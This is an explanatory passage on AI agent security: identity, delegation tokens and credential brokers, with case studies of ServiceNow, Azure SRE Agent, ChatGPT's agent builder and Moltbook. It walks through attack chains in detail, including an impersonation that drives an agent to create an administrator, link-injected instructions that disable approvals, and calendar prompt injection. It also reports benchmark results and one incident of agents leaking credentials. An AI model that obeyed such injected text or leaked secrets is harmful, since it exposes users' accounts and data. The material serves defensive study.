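ServiceNow's chatbot can take messages from outside programs such as Slack or Microsoft Teams, so an employee can order a laptop without opening ServiceNow. When a message arrives, the platform has to establish which program sent it and which employee wrote it. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that both checks were weak in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. Outside programs authenticated with a fixed secret that ServiceNow had made the same for every customer. The platform identified the employee by the email address in the message, without requiring a password or second factor. Anyone who knew the secret could therefore send messages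 as any employee of any customer that had these connections switched on. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher.

Costello considered the impersonation alone a fairly minor risk. An outsider could pose as an administrator and ask a human on the support desk to create an account, but the reply would go to an address the outsider didn't control.

AI agents made the flaw much worse. An outsider could start them through the same entry point, including agents that the customer had never deployed to a chat channel, as long as the agents were active and the impersonated user had permission. One example agent that ServiceNow supplied to customers could create records in any table, and its ID was the same for every customer. In AppOmni's test, an outsider posing as an administrator told this agent to create a user and give it the administrator role. The outsider then used the ordinary password reset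 to log in as that user.

The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Its question went to the address the attacker couldn't read, so the attacker waited eight to ten seconds and then sent a second message telling the agent to proceed. This worked because the platform accepted approval from the same unverified sender who had made the request.

In MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, ServiceNow confirms that the BodySnatcher vulnerability could let someone without a login impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The entry gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability discovered so far, but that ranking is hard to test, and AppOmni sells a product that protects ServiceNow agents.

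ServiceNow received the report on 23 October 2025 and fixed the flaw a week later by changing the secret and removing the example agent. Customers who host the software themselves had to install an update. According to CyberScoop, ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. Costello objects that a customer can still build a powerful agent and connect it through a link that trusts an email address. Requiring a second factor when the platform first matches an outside user to an account would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage, even if the secret had leaked.

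Much of this was an ordinary security mistake, since a shared secret would have been wrong even in a product without AI. But it was the agent that turned a forged chat message into an administrator account.

### An unauthenticated connection at Microsoft

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that monitors a company's cloud systems and can repair them. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. On 2 April 2026, Microsoft disclosed that improper authentication had let an unauthorised attacker obtain information from the agent over a network. The fault was in a component that carries live messages to and from the agent.

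Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical, with a score of 8.6 out of 10. An attacker needed no existing permissions or action by a victim, and could read information but not change it. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers, reported no exploitation, and credited Yanir Tsarimi, working with the security company Enclave. Neither the advisory nor the matching catalogue entry, MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), specifies which check was missing or what information an attacker could see, so they don't establish whether one customer could read another's conversations.

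Azure SRE Agent handles authority differently from LangSmith. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that each agent has its own identity, with permissions that the customer assigns when creating it. The agent uses those permissions first. If they don't cover an action, it asks an administrator for approval to use the administrator's permissions for that one operation. Ordinary users cannot give this approval. The same procedure applies to scheduled runs.

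This arrangement removes one of the dangers in the LangSmith design, because naming Ann in a stored run would not by itself give the run Ann's permissions. The platform still needs to check who is giving the agent orders and who is receiving its output. Even an agent on the lower permission level can read logs and monitoring data for the systems it manages, so someone who can see its output might learn a good deal without giving it any commands.

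Another flaw in the same product followed in August 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes missing authorisation that let someone with legitimate access gain extra privileges, and gives it a severity score of 9.9. The April flaw, by contrast, was a failure of authentication. The Dutch cybersecurity agency NCSC lists the August flaw among those already fixed centrally.

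### The right user, but someone else's instructions

ChatGPT's builder for Workspace Agents, OpenAI's agents for companies, could be hijacked even though it identified its user correctly. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported that a stranger could write instructions for a new agent and put them in a link to the real ChatGPT site. The builder would then carry them out in the account of whoever clicked the link.

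In a builder session, the user normally describes the agent, chooses which connected services it may use, sets which actions need approval, tests it and publishes it. But the builder also accepted a description from the web address, and Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* reports that the page submitted this text as soon as it loaded. For the attack to work, the victim had to be logged in, with access to Workspace Agents and at least one service already connected.

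In Zenity's test, the text in the link instructed the builder to attach every service the victim had already connected and leave out any that would need new consent, so no permission screen appeared. It also had the builder turn off approvals for Outlook, publish the agent and set it to run every five minutes. At each run, the agent would check the victim's inbox for tasks emailed by the attacker, carry them out and email back the results. The builder's preview immediately ran the agent for real, though a user might take the preview for a harmless trial run.

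The attack is a version of cross-site request forgery. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* explains that in this kind of attack, a bad link or page makes someone unknowingly perform an action under their own login. Websites usually defend against this by including an unpredictable value in their own pages and refusing requests that lack it. That would probably not have been enough here, because OpenAI's genuine page was submitting the text and could have supplied the value too. Placing the text in the box and waiting for the user to press a button would have been safer, although some people would have pressed it.

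The second cause Zenity Labs identifies is that ordinary text could change the approval settings. A company might rely on those settings to stop an agent from sending mail without approval, but the instructions they were supposed to restrict could turn them off. Closing the link alone would not fix this, because someone who got text into the builder another way could try the same thing unless OpenAI also stopped text from changing the settings.

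OpenAI received the report on 4 June 2026 and fixed the vulnerability on 8 June. Zenity describes only its own test and mentions no real victims.

After the click, the forged agent would have been hard to tell from a legitimate one by identity. Its record named the victim as creator, the victim's login had been valid at the time, and every later run was in the victim's name. A worker that checked these details on every run would have found them correct.

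### The four cases compared

| Case | What the attacker needed | What the platform trusted | What it should have checked | Boundary that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith Agent Builder | An account, plus the victim's user and tenant IDs | The user named in a stored run that the sender could overwrite | Whether that user's login had created the run | Between customers |
| ServiceNow | The shared secret and a victim's email address | The secret and the email address | A login or second factor from the person named | Between outsiders and any customer, and between one customer's users |
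| Azure SRE Agent (April 2026) | A network connection | An improperly authenticated connection | Who was connecting | Between outsiders and a customer, at least |
| ChatGPT agent builder | One click by a logged-in user with a connected service | Text from a web address | Whether the user meant to submit it | Between a stranger and a user's own agents |

None of the four attacks in the table requires much of the attacker. The LangSmith attack is the most intricate and needed the most preparation, while the ChatGPT attack needed the victim to make a mistake. Researchers found all four, and the three vendors that commented on misuse in these sources reported none.

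### How to bind a run to its user

The platform should take a user's identity only from the verified login and store it where requests can't change it. LangSmith's server took the identity from the login but stored it in a block of settings that customers could also fill in. If the user ID had been in a separate database column, a duplicate block of settings could not have replaced it. In ServiceNow's case, the email address came from the sender, so it didn't prove who the sender was.

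The server should reject any request that contains an unknown field. The order of operations matters as much as the list of allowed fields. LangSmith's server wrote the protected field first and renamed fields afterwards, so it protected a version of the record that it never stored. A server should clean the request first and then check exactly what it will save, or refuse any request that needs cleaning. A rigid list will break some of the custom settings that agent platforms invite customers to add. Keeping those settings in a separate area, which the worker never uses to determine identity, would avoid most of this trouble.

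An ordinary edit should not be able to change an agent's owner. Companies need to transfer agents when staff leave, but a transfer can be a separate operation that the new owner has to accept. Ann would then have seen a stranger offering her an agent, and the attacker's ten seconds would have run out before she decided whether to accept it.

Every program that reads a signed token should verify the signature, even if it needs only the expiry date. That check alone might not have protected LangSmith. 0xn3va had also considered taking a genuine service key from the attacker's own run and reusing it in the last minute before it expired. The signature would have been valid, and the renewal code would still have issued the new key to the current user, Ann, because it didn't check whose key it was replacing. A renewed key should go to the person named in the old one, and the run should end if that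 person isn't the current user.

The worker should check again when it starts, but checking only that the current user owned the agent would not have stopped the LangSmith attack, because by then the victim did own it. The server could instead sign the run's ID, the verified user's ID and the agent's ID together when it creates the run. The worker would verify that signature, compare the signed user with the current user, and confirm that the agent still had the same owner. It would have to treat a missing signature as a failure, because otherwise an attacker could leave it out. A legitimate transfer would cancel any runs still waiting, which seems a minor drawback. Tokens that record delegation extend the same idea to cases where one agent passes work to another.

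These rules would have blocked the LangSmith attack chain at several points, and the first would have stopped the impersonation at ServiceNow. They would not have stopped the forged ChatGPT agent, because its user, session and owner were all genuine. To prevent that kind of attack, the platform needs the user to deliberately confirm before it publishes an agent or loosens its approvals, using a control that neither a link nor a chat message can operate. The confirmation step at ServiceNow failed because it lacked such a control. A separate screen will annoy people who chose the builder so they could create an agent by describing it in a sentence, but it could be limited to the few changes that let an agent act without supervision, such as turning off approval for outgoing mail.

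## Proving which agent is acting and who authorised it

Within one platform, binding a run to the right user establishes which agent is acting and who authorised it. A calendar, bank or forum that receives a request from an outside agent has less information. When a program connects and identifies itself as Ann's agent, the service needs to know whether it is the same agent that connected yesterday, whether Ann is its operator, and what she allowed it to do. The service has to establish each of these separately, because it may recognise an agent without knowing whose it is, or know that it is Ann's and wrongly assume that she lets it delete appointments.

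### How Moltbook answered in early 2026

Moltbook issued each agent one long-lived key at registration and used it to recognise the agent when it returned. The key was a bearer token, so it showed only that the sender had a copy. After the open database let anyone copy the keys, Moltbook had to replace them all.

Moltbook used a "claim" to show who was behind an agent. According to The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, Moltbook generated a verification code, which the owner posted on their social media account, normally on X. The post proves that whoever controlled the X account at that moment also had the code. This is decent evidence of who owns the agent if the account belongs to a well-known person, but poor evidence if the account is new. The claim also doesn't authenticate anything the agent writes afterwards, and most registered agents were never claimed.

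Moltbook kept no record of what an owner had authorised. Zahra Timsah, who runs a company that sells AI governance software, told Fortune that misbehaviour is bound to happen when nobody has properly defined an agent's scope, and gave Moltbook as an example. Without a recorded limit, a site can't tell whether an agent is exceeding its instructions.

### People posing as agents

People could post on Moltbook by sending the same web request that an agent sends. *humans can post on moltbook*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a short script for doing this without setting up an agent. Moltbook's check of the key in the request worked, but the key only identified an account. The site was built on the assumption that a machine was using it.

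The same LessWrong post estimates that people probably wrote two-thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts. It also flags 93 posts as showing an interest in gaining power, the kind that had alarmed many readers, and attributes 54 of them to people. These attributions are guesses, because the site's records didn't show whether a person or a bot wrote each post. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article which argues that even the posts bots wrote were "more puppetry than autonomy", because people had created the accounts and written the prompts.

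In February 2026, Moltbook added a test meant to admit only machines. Before a post goes up, the sender has to solve an arithmetic puzzle written in garbled text, which a language model can read within the time limit but most people can't. A person can still write a script that passes the puzzle to a chatbot and then publish whatever they like.

A correct answer to the test shows that a language model was available when the post went up, but not that the model wrote the post, that it belongs to the named agent, or that the agent's owner wanted the post published. An intruder with a stolen agent key and a chatbot subscription would pass. The test makes casual impersonation more inconvenient, which may be useful on a forum, but it doesn't solve the original problem of establishing whose agent is posting.

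### Credentials that expire quickly

The simplest improvement on Moltbook's key is a token that expires after a few minutes. If a credential lasts for a period L and a thief is equally likely to copy it at any moment in that period, the stolen copy works for L/2 on average.

| Lifetime of the credential | Average time a stolen copy keeps working |
|---|---|
| One year | 182.5 days |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

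The yearly credential gives the thief 35,040 times as long. The gap is smaller in practice because someone may notice the theft and cancel the key, but noticing can take a while. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes how attackers stole the tokens that more than 700 organisations had given to Drift, a sales chatbot made by Salesloft. The attackers began using the tokens on 8 August 2025, and Drift cancelled its credentials on 20 August. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, didn't hear about the theft until 23 August.

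Short token lifetimes protect best against a thief who sees a token only once, for instance in an old log file or a copied database. They do little against a thief who can keep stealing new tokens or get a stolen one renewed, as 0xn3va did at LangSmith.

### Tokens that work only for their holder

A holder-bound token in most cases prevents a thief from using a stolen token even in the few minutes before it expires. The agent creates a linked pair of keys, one private and one public. It keeps the private key, and the token service writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the agent uses its private key to sign a short statement that includes the time and the address it is calling. The receiving service checks that signature against the fingerprint. Someone who copies the token from a log can't use it because they can't produce the signature.

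Two internet standards describe ways to do this. DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, works roughly as described above. Mutual TLS ties the token to a certificate that the agent uses when it opens the encrypted connection.

Neither helps if an intruder has taken over the agent's process, because the private key is there too. Even an intruder who can't extract the key can still make the process sign with it. The binding therefore protects against leaks of stored or transmitted tokens, which would include the leak at Moltbook, but not against an intruder who controls the machine.

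### An identity for the running program

An agent with a short-lived token must prove its identity again to get the next one. If it uses a password stored on disk, a thief can steal the password instead of the token.

SPIFFE, an open standard for program identity, lets a program prove its identity without a stored password. When the program starts, software on the host checks facts that the program can't easily fake, such as which machine and container it is running in. If these match a description an administrator registered beforehand, the program receives a short-lived identity document, which it can renew for as long as it runs. The certificate in Benkovich and Valkov's design serves a similar purpose.

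The identity is only as specific as the registered description. Because LangSmith ran every customer's agents on the same code, an identity for "the worker program" would have been the same for Ann's agent and the attacker's. On such a platform, each run needs its own identity, which the platform must issue before loading anything a customer can edit.

### One token for the person and the agent

None of this identifies Ann. Platforms have often handled that by giving the agent a token in her name alone, so the receiving service can't tell Ann from her agent. Under an alternative standard called OAuth Token Exchange, the agent presents proof of Ann's authority and its own identity to a token service. The token service checks both and issues a new token that lists Ann and the agent separately. If Ann is asleep when a scheduled run starts, the token service has to rely on a permission she recorded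 earlier.

Here is an invented token for the agent that prepares Ann's morning plan:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | login.example | The service that issued the token |
| sub | Ann | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| act | morning-plan, run 4182 | The agent making the request |
| aud | calendar.example | The only service that should accept the token |
| scope | Read today's events | What the agent may do |
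| iat | 08:00:00 | Time of issue |
| exp | 08:15:00 | Time of expiry |
| cnf | Fingerprint of run 4182's public key | The key the holder must prove it has |

The issuer signs the whole token, so changing any field makes it invalid. Kolhe, who works on agent products at the identity company Okta, recommends the fields for issuer, person, agent, audience and scope. AWS's published sample of its own short-lived tokens also expires 900 seconds after issue, but it identifies only a program. That is enough for a nightly backup job that acts for nobody in particular, but access to Ann's calendar requires a token that also identifies the person the agent is acting for.

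A token service of this kind would have stopped the LangSmith attack at a different point. Even with the run and the agent both in Ann's name, the service would have checked for her permission covering that agent, which she had never given.

### *Delegation Without Trust*

Delegation becomes harder to check when Ann's agent passes part of its job to a second agent, which may call a third. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines whether existing software and standards can control authority along such a chain. The paper assumes that an attacker controls everything the language model outputs. A system passes only if the agent still can't exceed its delegated authority, can't use a stolen credential from elsewhere, and leaves a record of who authorised what.

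They consider four adversaries. The first tricks an agent into misusing authority it legitimately has, which is the confused deputy problem again. The second steals a token and replays it from a different machine. The third uses injected text to make an agent request or use permissions its task doesn't need. The fourth is a helper agent that is already compromised and has more authority than its share of the work requires.

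The authors derive eight requirements from these. The table lists each requirement with the default behaviour of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and the standards that the authors judge to meet it fully. Macaroons and Biscuit are two token designs that let any holder add restrictions but let nobody remove them.

| Requirement | MCP rules of July 2026 | Standards that meet it fully |
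|---|---|---|
| Anyone can trace authority at each step back to a person's grant | Partly | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Each delegation can narrow authority but never widen it | No | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A token works only for its holder | Partly | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials are short-lived | Yes | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Keys change automatically | Partly | SPIFFE |
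| Cancelling authority takes effect promptly at every checkpoint | Partly | None |
| A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to its chain of grants | No | None |
| Something other than the model decides what to allow | Partly | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

The paper compares MCP with three software kits for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three kits met any of the eight requirements or stopped any of the four adversaries. MCP partly resisted token replay but not the other three adversaries. None of the kits claims to control access, which their makers leave to the developer. The paper's criticism is that a developer may not notice the gap this default leaves.

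The authors tested LangGraph by running the attacks, with a script playing the part of a hijacked model. They assessed CrewAI and AutoGen by reading the code, and MCP by reading the specification. Their judgements about standards also rest on their own reading, and at least a few need rechecking. In their comparison of agent software, they rate MCP as having partial automatic key changes and partial cancellation but no audit log. In their comparison of standards, they rate the same MCP rules as having a partial audit log but no automatic key changes or cancellation. The main finding about the kits is better supported, because a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which the authors cite, also found that LangGraph by default doesn't recheck the details of each action a model requests.

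Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that the parts exist but nobody has combined them into a standard for a token whose permissions narrow at each step, that works only for the receiving agent, expires quickly, and is checked outside the model. Their table suggests that even a combination of all nine standards they list would not meet the eight requirements, because none fully provides prompt cancellation or a tamper-evident log. Cancellation also came late in the Drift theft.

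They built a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that issues the narrower tokens and checks every tool call. It blocked all four adversaries and 11 direct attacks on its own design, including stripping restrictions from a token and using one after it expired. It also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, as any correct signature check should. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised helper agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it held an unrestricted bearer token. They acknowledge that the size of this gap depends on how small they made the tasks. The more general result is that the damage a compromised helper can do stays the same as the company adds systems. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. A broker that agents have to reach over a network would take longer, but still far less time than a model needs to answer.

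One test succeeded for the attacker, as the authors expected. Someone who could present the victim's program identity could use the victim's stolen token.

The claim to have blocked the confused deputy needs qualifying, because a broker that checks permissions can stop this attack only if the misuse falls outside the permission. If Ann's agent may send email to anyone, the broker will let it send her diary to a stranger. The authors also sell a product built on the same principles. They haven't released the broker's code, and they haven't yet tested the broker with a live model or inside any of the kits they criticise.

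### Where the standards stand

Most of the parts are finished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued those for token exchange and mutual TLS in 2020 and for DPoP in 2023. OAuth 2.1, which updates the rules for letting one service act on a user's account at another, is still a draft. In March 2026, Kolhe pointed to another IETF draft, on carrying identity and restrictions between organisations' systems. Without something like it, a "read-only" limit set by Ann's employer may stop applying when the agent reaches a supplier. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard, published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025 that can guide later work, but developers can't test products against it.

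Work on agents in particular is at an earlier stage. The US standards agency asked basic questions in NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February: what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should last beyond one task, and how to issue and cancel an agent's keys. More than 600 formal responses came in, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session, which mentions a demonstration project as still planned. NIST has since published a summary of the comments, and NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as open to further ones, with no fixed deadline. (SI is the US government's current term for AI.)

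NIST staff have written a series of blog posts on agent identity. Fisher (2026) began the series in August with *Back to the Future*, arguing for a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST has completed one related document, its final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from theft and misuse, which it announced in September (NIST, 2026). These guidelines apply well beyond agents.

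PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the intelligence official Doug Cossa as saying in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

MCP has moved faster, and its revision of 28 July 2026 requires each token to specify the server it is for, so a malicious tool server that receives Ann's token can't use it at her bank. The revision also removed sessions from the core protocol, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 Servers on AWS* explains. A server can no longer rely on an opening exchange to identify later requests, so every request must include proof of identity. The article's example system checks the token at the entrance and again inside the program that does the work.

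But the protocol still doesn't narrow authority as it passes from one agent to the next or record the chain between them, and many servers don't follow even the simpler rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40 per cent of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools with no authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. For an operator choosing tools today, these failures matter more than the features missing from the specification.

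### What the large clouds offer

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has sold an identity service for agents since 2025. Biometric Update's *Amazon releases identity and access management service for agentic AI* describes a directory of agents with separate controls over who may use an agent and what the agent may access, either for itself or for a user who has consented.

At the start of December 2026, AWS went further and previewed identities for individual running agents, using SPIFFE. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) reports that companies had often let several programs share one role, so an intruder who got into one program had the access of them all. AWS now compares the environment a program is running in with a template and issues the program its own credential. Tokens last at most an hour. Certificates last 12 hours by default, which an administrator can reduce to one hour. By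 the calculation above, a stolen one-hour token would work for 30 minutes on average.

AWS describes the aim as giving each agent "no more access than the person it's working for". That limit is generous, since an agent that only reads Ann's calendar doesn't need her authority to approve invoices. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* notes that in the preview, an agent running under a broad role gets everything the role allows, whatever its identity document contains. Customers will have to do the tedious work of narrowing those roles themselves.

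AWS can also now record whether a person or their agent took an action. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates this for agents that run on engineers' laptops. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex leave a session number in the settings of each program they start. Steele's method passes that number to the company's login service, which adds it to the login token, and AWS copies it into its activity log. An administrator can then trace a deleted storage folder to the agent session that deleted it. The method relies on agents not trying to hide their activity. Steele considers this a fair assumption, and it is for honest mistakes, but it is weaker for a hijacked agent because an attacker who can run commands on the laptop may be able to erase the session number first.

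A program can also use its identity from one cloud in another. Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* explains how a program running at AWS can exchange its AWS token for access through Entra, Microsoft's identity service, so that nobody has to store a Microsoft password at Amazon. This exchange transfers the program's identity, while the IETF draft is meant to standardise how to transfer Ann's permission and its limits along with it.

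### Injected text can still steer an identified agent

Suppose someone sends Ann a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to post her appointments in a public Slack channel, and her agent obeys. Identity checks can't catch this, because the agent presents fresh tokens that are bound to the right run and correctly identify Ann. Identity checks couldn't have caught the forged ChatGPT agent either.

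Kolhe describes how text planted in customer records could have led an agent in Salesforce's Agentforce product to send data to an outside address. Salesforce responded by restricting the agent to a list of addresses it could send data to. Identifying the agent more reliably would not have prevented the problem.

Verifying an agent's identity doesn't prevent someone from steering it, but the permissions tied to that identity can limit the damage. If the token for Ann's calendar permits only reading, a hidden instruction can't make the agent cancel her meetings. If the Slack token covers one private channel, the agent can't post to a public one. The protection depends on how narrowly each token is scoped, and Ann may resist narrow limits because she got an assistant to avoid planning every step. An agent that answers whatever email arrives needs broad access, so limiting its tokens gives little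 protection.

### What it costs in privacy

Attaching an owner's name to everything an agent does also makes the owner easier to track. If Ann's agent books a clinic appointment, joins a political forum and looks for a new job, tokens with her name in them would let those services combine their records. Moltbook went further by asking owners to announce publicly which agent was theirs when they claimed it. Stored owner records can also be stolen, and the leak of Moltbook's database exposed about 17,000 owners.

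Much of this loss of privacy is avoidable, because a name is needed only to identify the operator. A service can recognise a returning agent by its public key and read its limits from the token without learning anything about Ann. To identify her as the operator, the issuer can give each service a different code in place of her name. The code stays the same on every visit, but services can't use it to match their records with each other. If the agent does harm, the issuer can look up the code. Digital wallets are another option. They can let people prove a single fact, such as that a verified adult is responsible for an agent, without revealing who that adult is. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a submission to NIST from a company that builds such wallets, argues that identity systems like these can be adapted for agents.

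These methods hide Ann's identity from the services but not from the issuer, which can still see which agent belongs to whom and often where it goes. She has to trust the issuer to keep that record safe and disclose it only for good reason. Most people would probably accept this for an agent that moves money, as they already do with a bank. A forum may not need to demand any identification beyond a stable key and a stated set of limits from an agent that only posts there.

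## Keeping the keys to outside services away from the agent

A token with narrow permissions that expires in minutes limits what a thief can do, but many services don't issue such tokens. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), many agent tools need a long-lived API key because the service behind them doesn't support OAuth. Someone has to store that key where it can be used for the agent's work, and the location largely determines who can steal it.

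| Where the credential is | Who can steal it | What someone steering the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's text (instructions, conversation, memory) | Anyone who can read a transcript, log or memory file, or get the agent to repeat it | Use it through the agent, or copy it and use it from anywhere |
| In the environment of the agent's process | Anyone who can run code there, or get the agent to run it | The same |
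| In a vault the agent can read | Anyone who can get the agent to fetch it and send it on | The same, for every entry the agent may open |
| Behind a credential broker | Someone who breaks into the broker or its store | Have the broker do anything it allows that agent to do, but not take the credential away |

### In the agent's text

When a developer writes a key into an agent's instructions, or a user pastes one into the chat, the platform copies it wherever it copies the conversation, and deleting the original message does not delete those copies. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages among the places where copies end up.

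Keys can also get into the text without anyone pasting them. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026) sampled 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to their agents, from a marketplace of about 170,000. They searched the code for secrets and ran it in a sandbox with mock credentials. They found 1,708 problems in 520 skills, about 3 per cent of the sample. Debug messages accounted for 73.5 per cent of the problems. Developers often have a program print its settings, which can include keys, to check that it works, and agent software passes whatever the program prints to the model.

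Three per cent sounds low, but operators install several skills. Someone who picked 20 at random from that sample would have about a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one that leaks. (Nobody picks at random, and popular skills may be better or worse than average.)

Once a key is in the text, an agent or its owner may publish it. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a scan of Moltbook's public posts and comments that found 572 strings resembling API keys, from 101 agents, but it doesn't establish how many of them worked. The OpenAI keys that Wiz found, by contrast, were in private messages. Coding agents can also expose secrets. Anthropic's Claude Code saves the approvals a user has marked "Don't ask again" in a local file, which some developers uploaded along with their code. The security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in older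 versions of code, shared settings and chat transcripts, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026).

### In the agent's process

Developers often put a key in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. This keeps the key out of the conversation, but any code running in the process can read it, and many agents routinely write and run code.

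Anthropic first built Managed Agents, its hosting service, with the agent's code and the credentials in one container. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a prompt injection in that design only had to get the model to read its own environment. An attacker who got the credentials could start new sessions without the original session's restrictions.

An agent can also leak these values without an attacker. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the computer's variables and leaked live passwords.

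### In a vault the agent can read

A vault is an encrypted store for secrets. It protects them from someone who copies the disk, and it lets an operator replace a key in one place. But if the agent fetches a secret directly, the secret ends up in the agent's process and often in the text the model processes, and the model's output determines where it is sent.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models make that decision. The researchers built a sandbox of 15 fictional services for banking, email, health and other everyday uses. They gave seven models invented account details and tools for opening pages and submitting forms. In some scenarios a user asked the agent to log in at a given address, while in others the agent only had to sort an inbox but had access to the whole vault of account details. The fake pages had flaws such as a misspelled address or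 a certificate warning. Each had a genuine counterpart, so a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. The researchers counted a leak only when a model submitted a value from the vault to an unauthorised page, whatever the model said about its behaviour.

All seven models leaked credentials, both when the user had asked them to log in and when they were only sorting the inbox. Every model leaked less while sorting the inbox but also left more genuine requests unfinished. When the user had asked for a login, giving the models the trusted addresses and telling them to check these reduced both leaks and unfinished requests for most models.

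A harder test used 768 phishing messages about things the user needed to do, such as paying a bill that was due. The correct address was in the vault or an older email. The most successful model logged in at the correct address without leaking anything in 27.7 per cent of cases, and the least successful never did. The seven models tested ranged from small downloadable ones to Claude Opus 4.8, so newer models may do better.

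On every request, a broker checks whether the page's address matches the one on record. Ordinary software can do this without reading the email that prompted the request.

### One calendar request through a broker

A credential broker is a separate service that adds the secret to an agent's request, so the agent never sees it. The steps below follow Anthropic's current design, in which a proxy acts as the broker. The task is Ann's morning plan, and the calendar service is invented. Before the first run, Ann signs in to her calendar, and the application she is using saves the resulting token in her vault. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes the secret fields as write-only, so an application can replace a token but can't read it back.

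| Step | What happens | Where the calendar token is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The timer starts a session linked to Ann's vault | Vault |
| 2 | The model asks for a tool call: list today's events | Vault |
| 3 | The platform passes the call to the broker, with a token that identifies the session | Vault |
| 4 | The broker finds the credential that Ann's vault holds for that calendar's address | Vault and broker |
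| 5 | The broker adds the calendar token and sends the request | Vault, broker and calendar service |
| 6 | The calendar service checks the token and returns the events to the broker | Vault, broker and calendar service |
| 7 | The broker passes the events to the agent | Vault |

The agent's side of the system handles the instructions, the session token, the request and the list of events. The calendar token travels only between the vault, the broker and the calendar service, which all run outside the agent's process. If an invitation contains a hidden instruction to print every password, the agent has no calendar token to print. The session token still needs protection, because someone who presented it to the broker might get requests made in Ann's name. The calendar service would not accept it, however.

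Many command-line programs read their key from an environment variable. The platform sets this variable to a meaningless placeholder, and the broker replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request leaves the sandbox for an approved address. If the key is changed, a running session uses the new one on its next call, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

The placeholder method fails when a program uses its key to calculate a signature, as AWS tools do, because a signature calculated from the placeholder is useless. If a program exchanges its key for a temporary token, the broker protects the key, but the token comes back into the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic tells developers to make that exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

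The broker can also expose a key if it replaces placeholders in a request's body, which holds the content, as well as in its headers, where services usually expect a key. It does both by default. Suppose someone steers an agent into writing the placeholder in a new page on Notion, a note-taking service. The broker would put the real Notion key into the page, where the agent could read it. Developers can prevent this by setting the broker to replace placeholders only in headers.

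Benkovich and Valkov use a simpler separation. They put each secret into the container that runs the tool needing it. This container sits next to the agent's but has its own files and processes. This keeps the key from the agent, though an intruder who takes over the tool would still get it.

Kenney and colleagues tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI, in September 2026. Code in its sandbox called GitHub without supplying a credential and got an authenticated reply. The testers found no credentials in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 file locations where programs usually keep them. They also called three services that send back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the credential. All 16 probes gave the expected security result. This was a small functional check by the product's maker, and it didn't cover approved services that redirect the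 request or that an attacker controls.

### Why a broker doesn't prevent misuse

Suppose the hidden instruction in the invitation is to cancel all of Ann's meetings. Her agent sends the broker a request to delete the events. The broker recognises Ann's session and adds the token, as designed, and the calendar service deletes the events. The attack succeeds without anyone stealing the token.

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding a broker, on a scale that goes up to 25. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, but the score for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the small drop for excessive permissions makes sense, because a token that can delete events can still delete them when it is stored in a vault.

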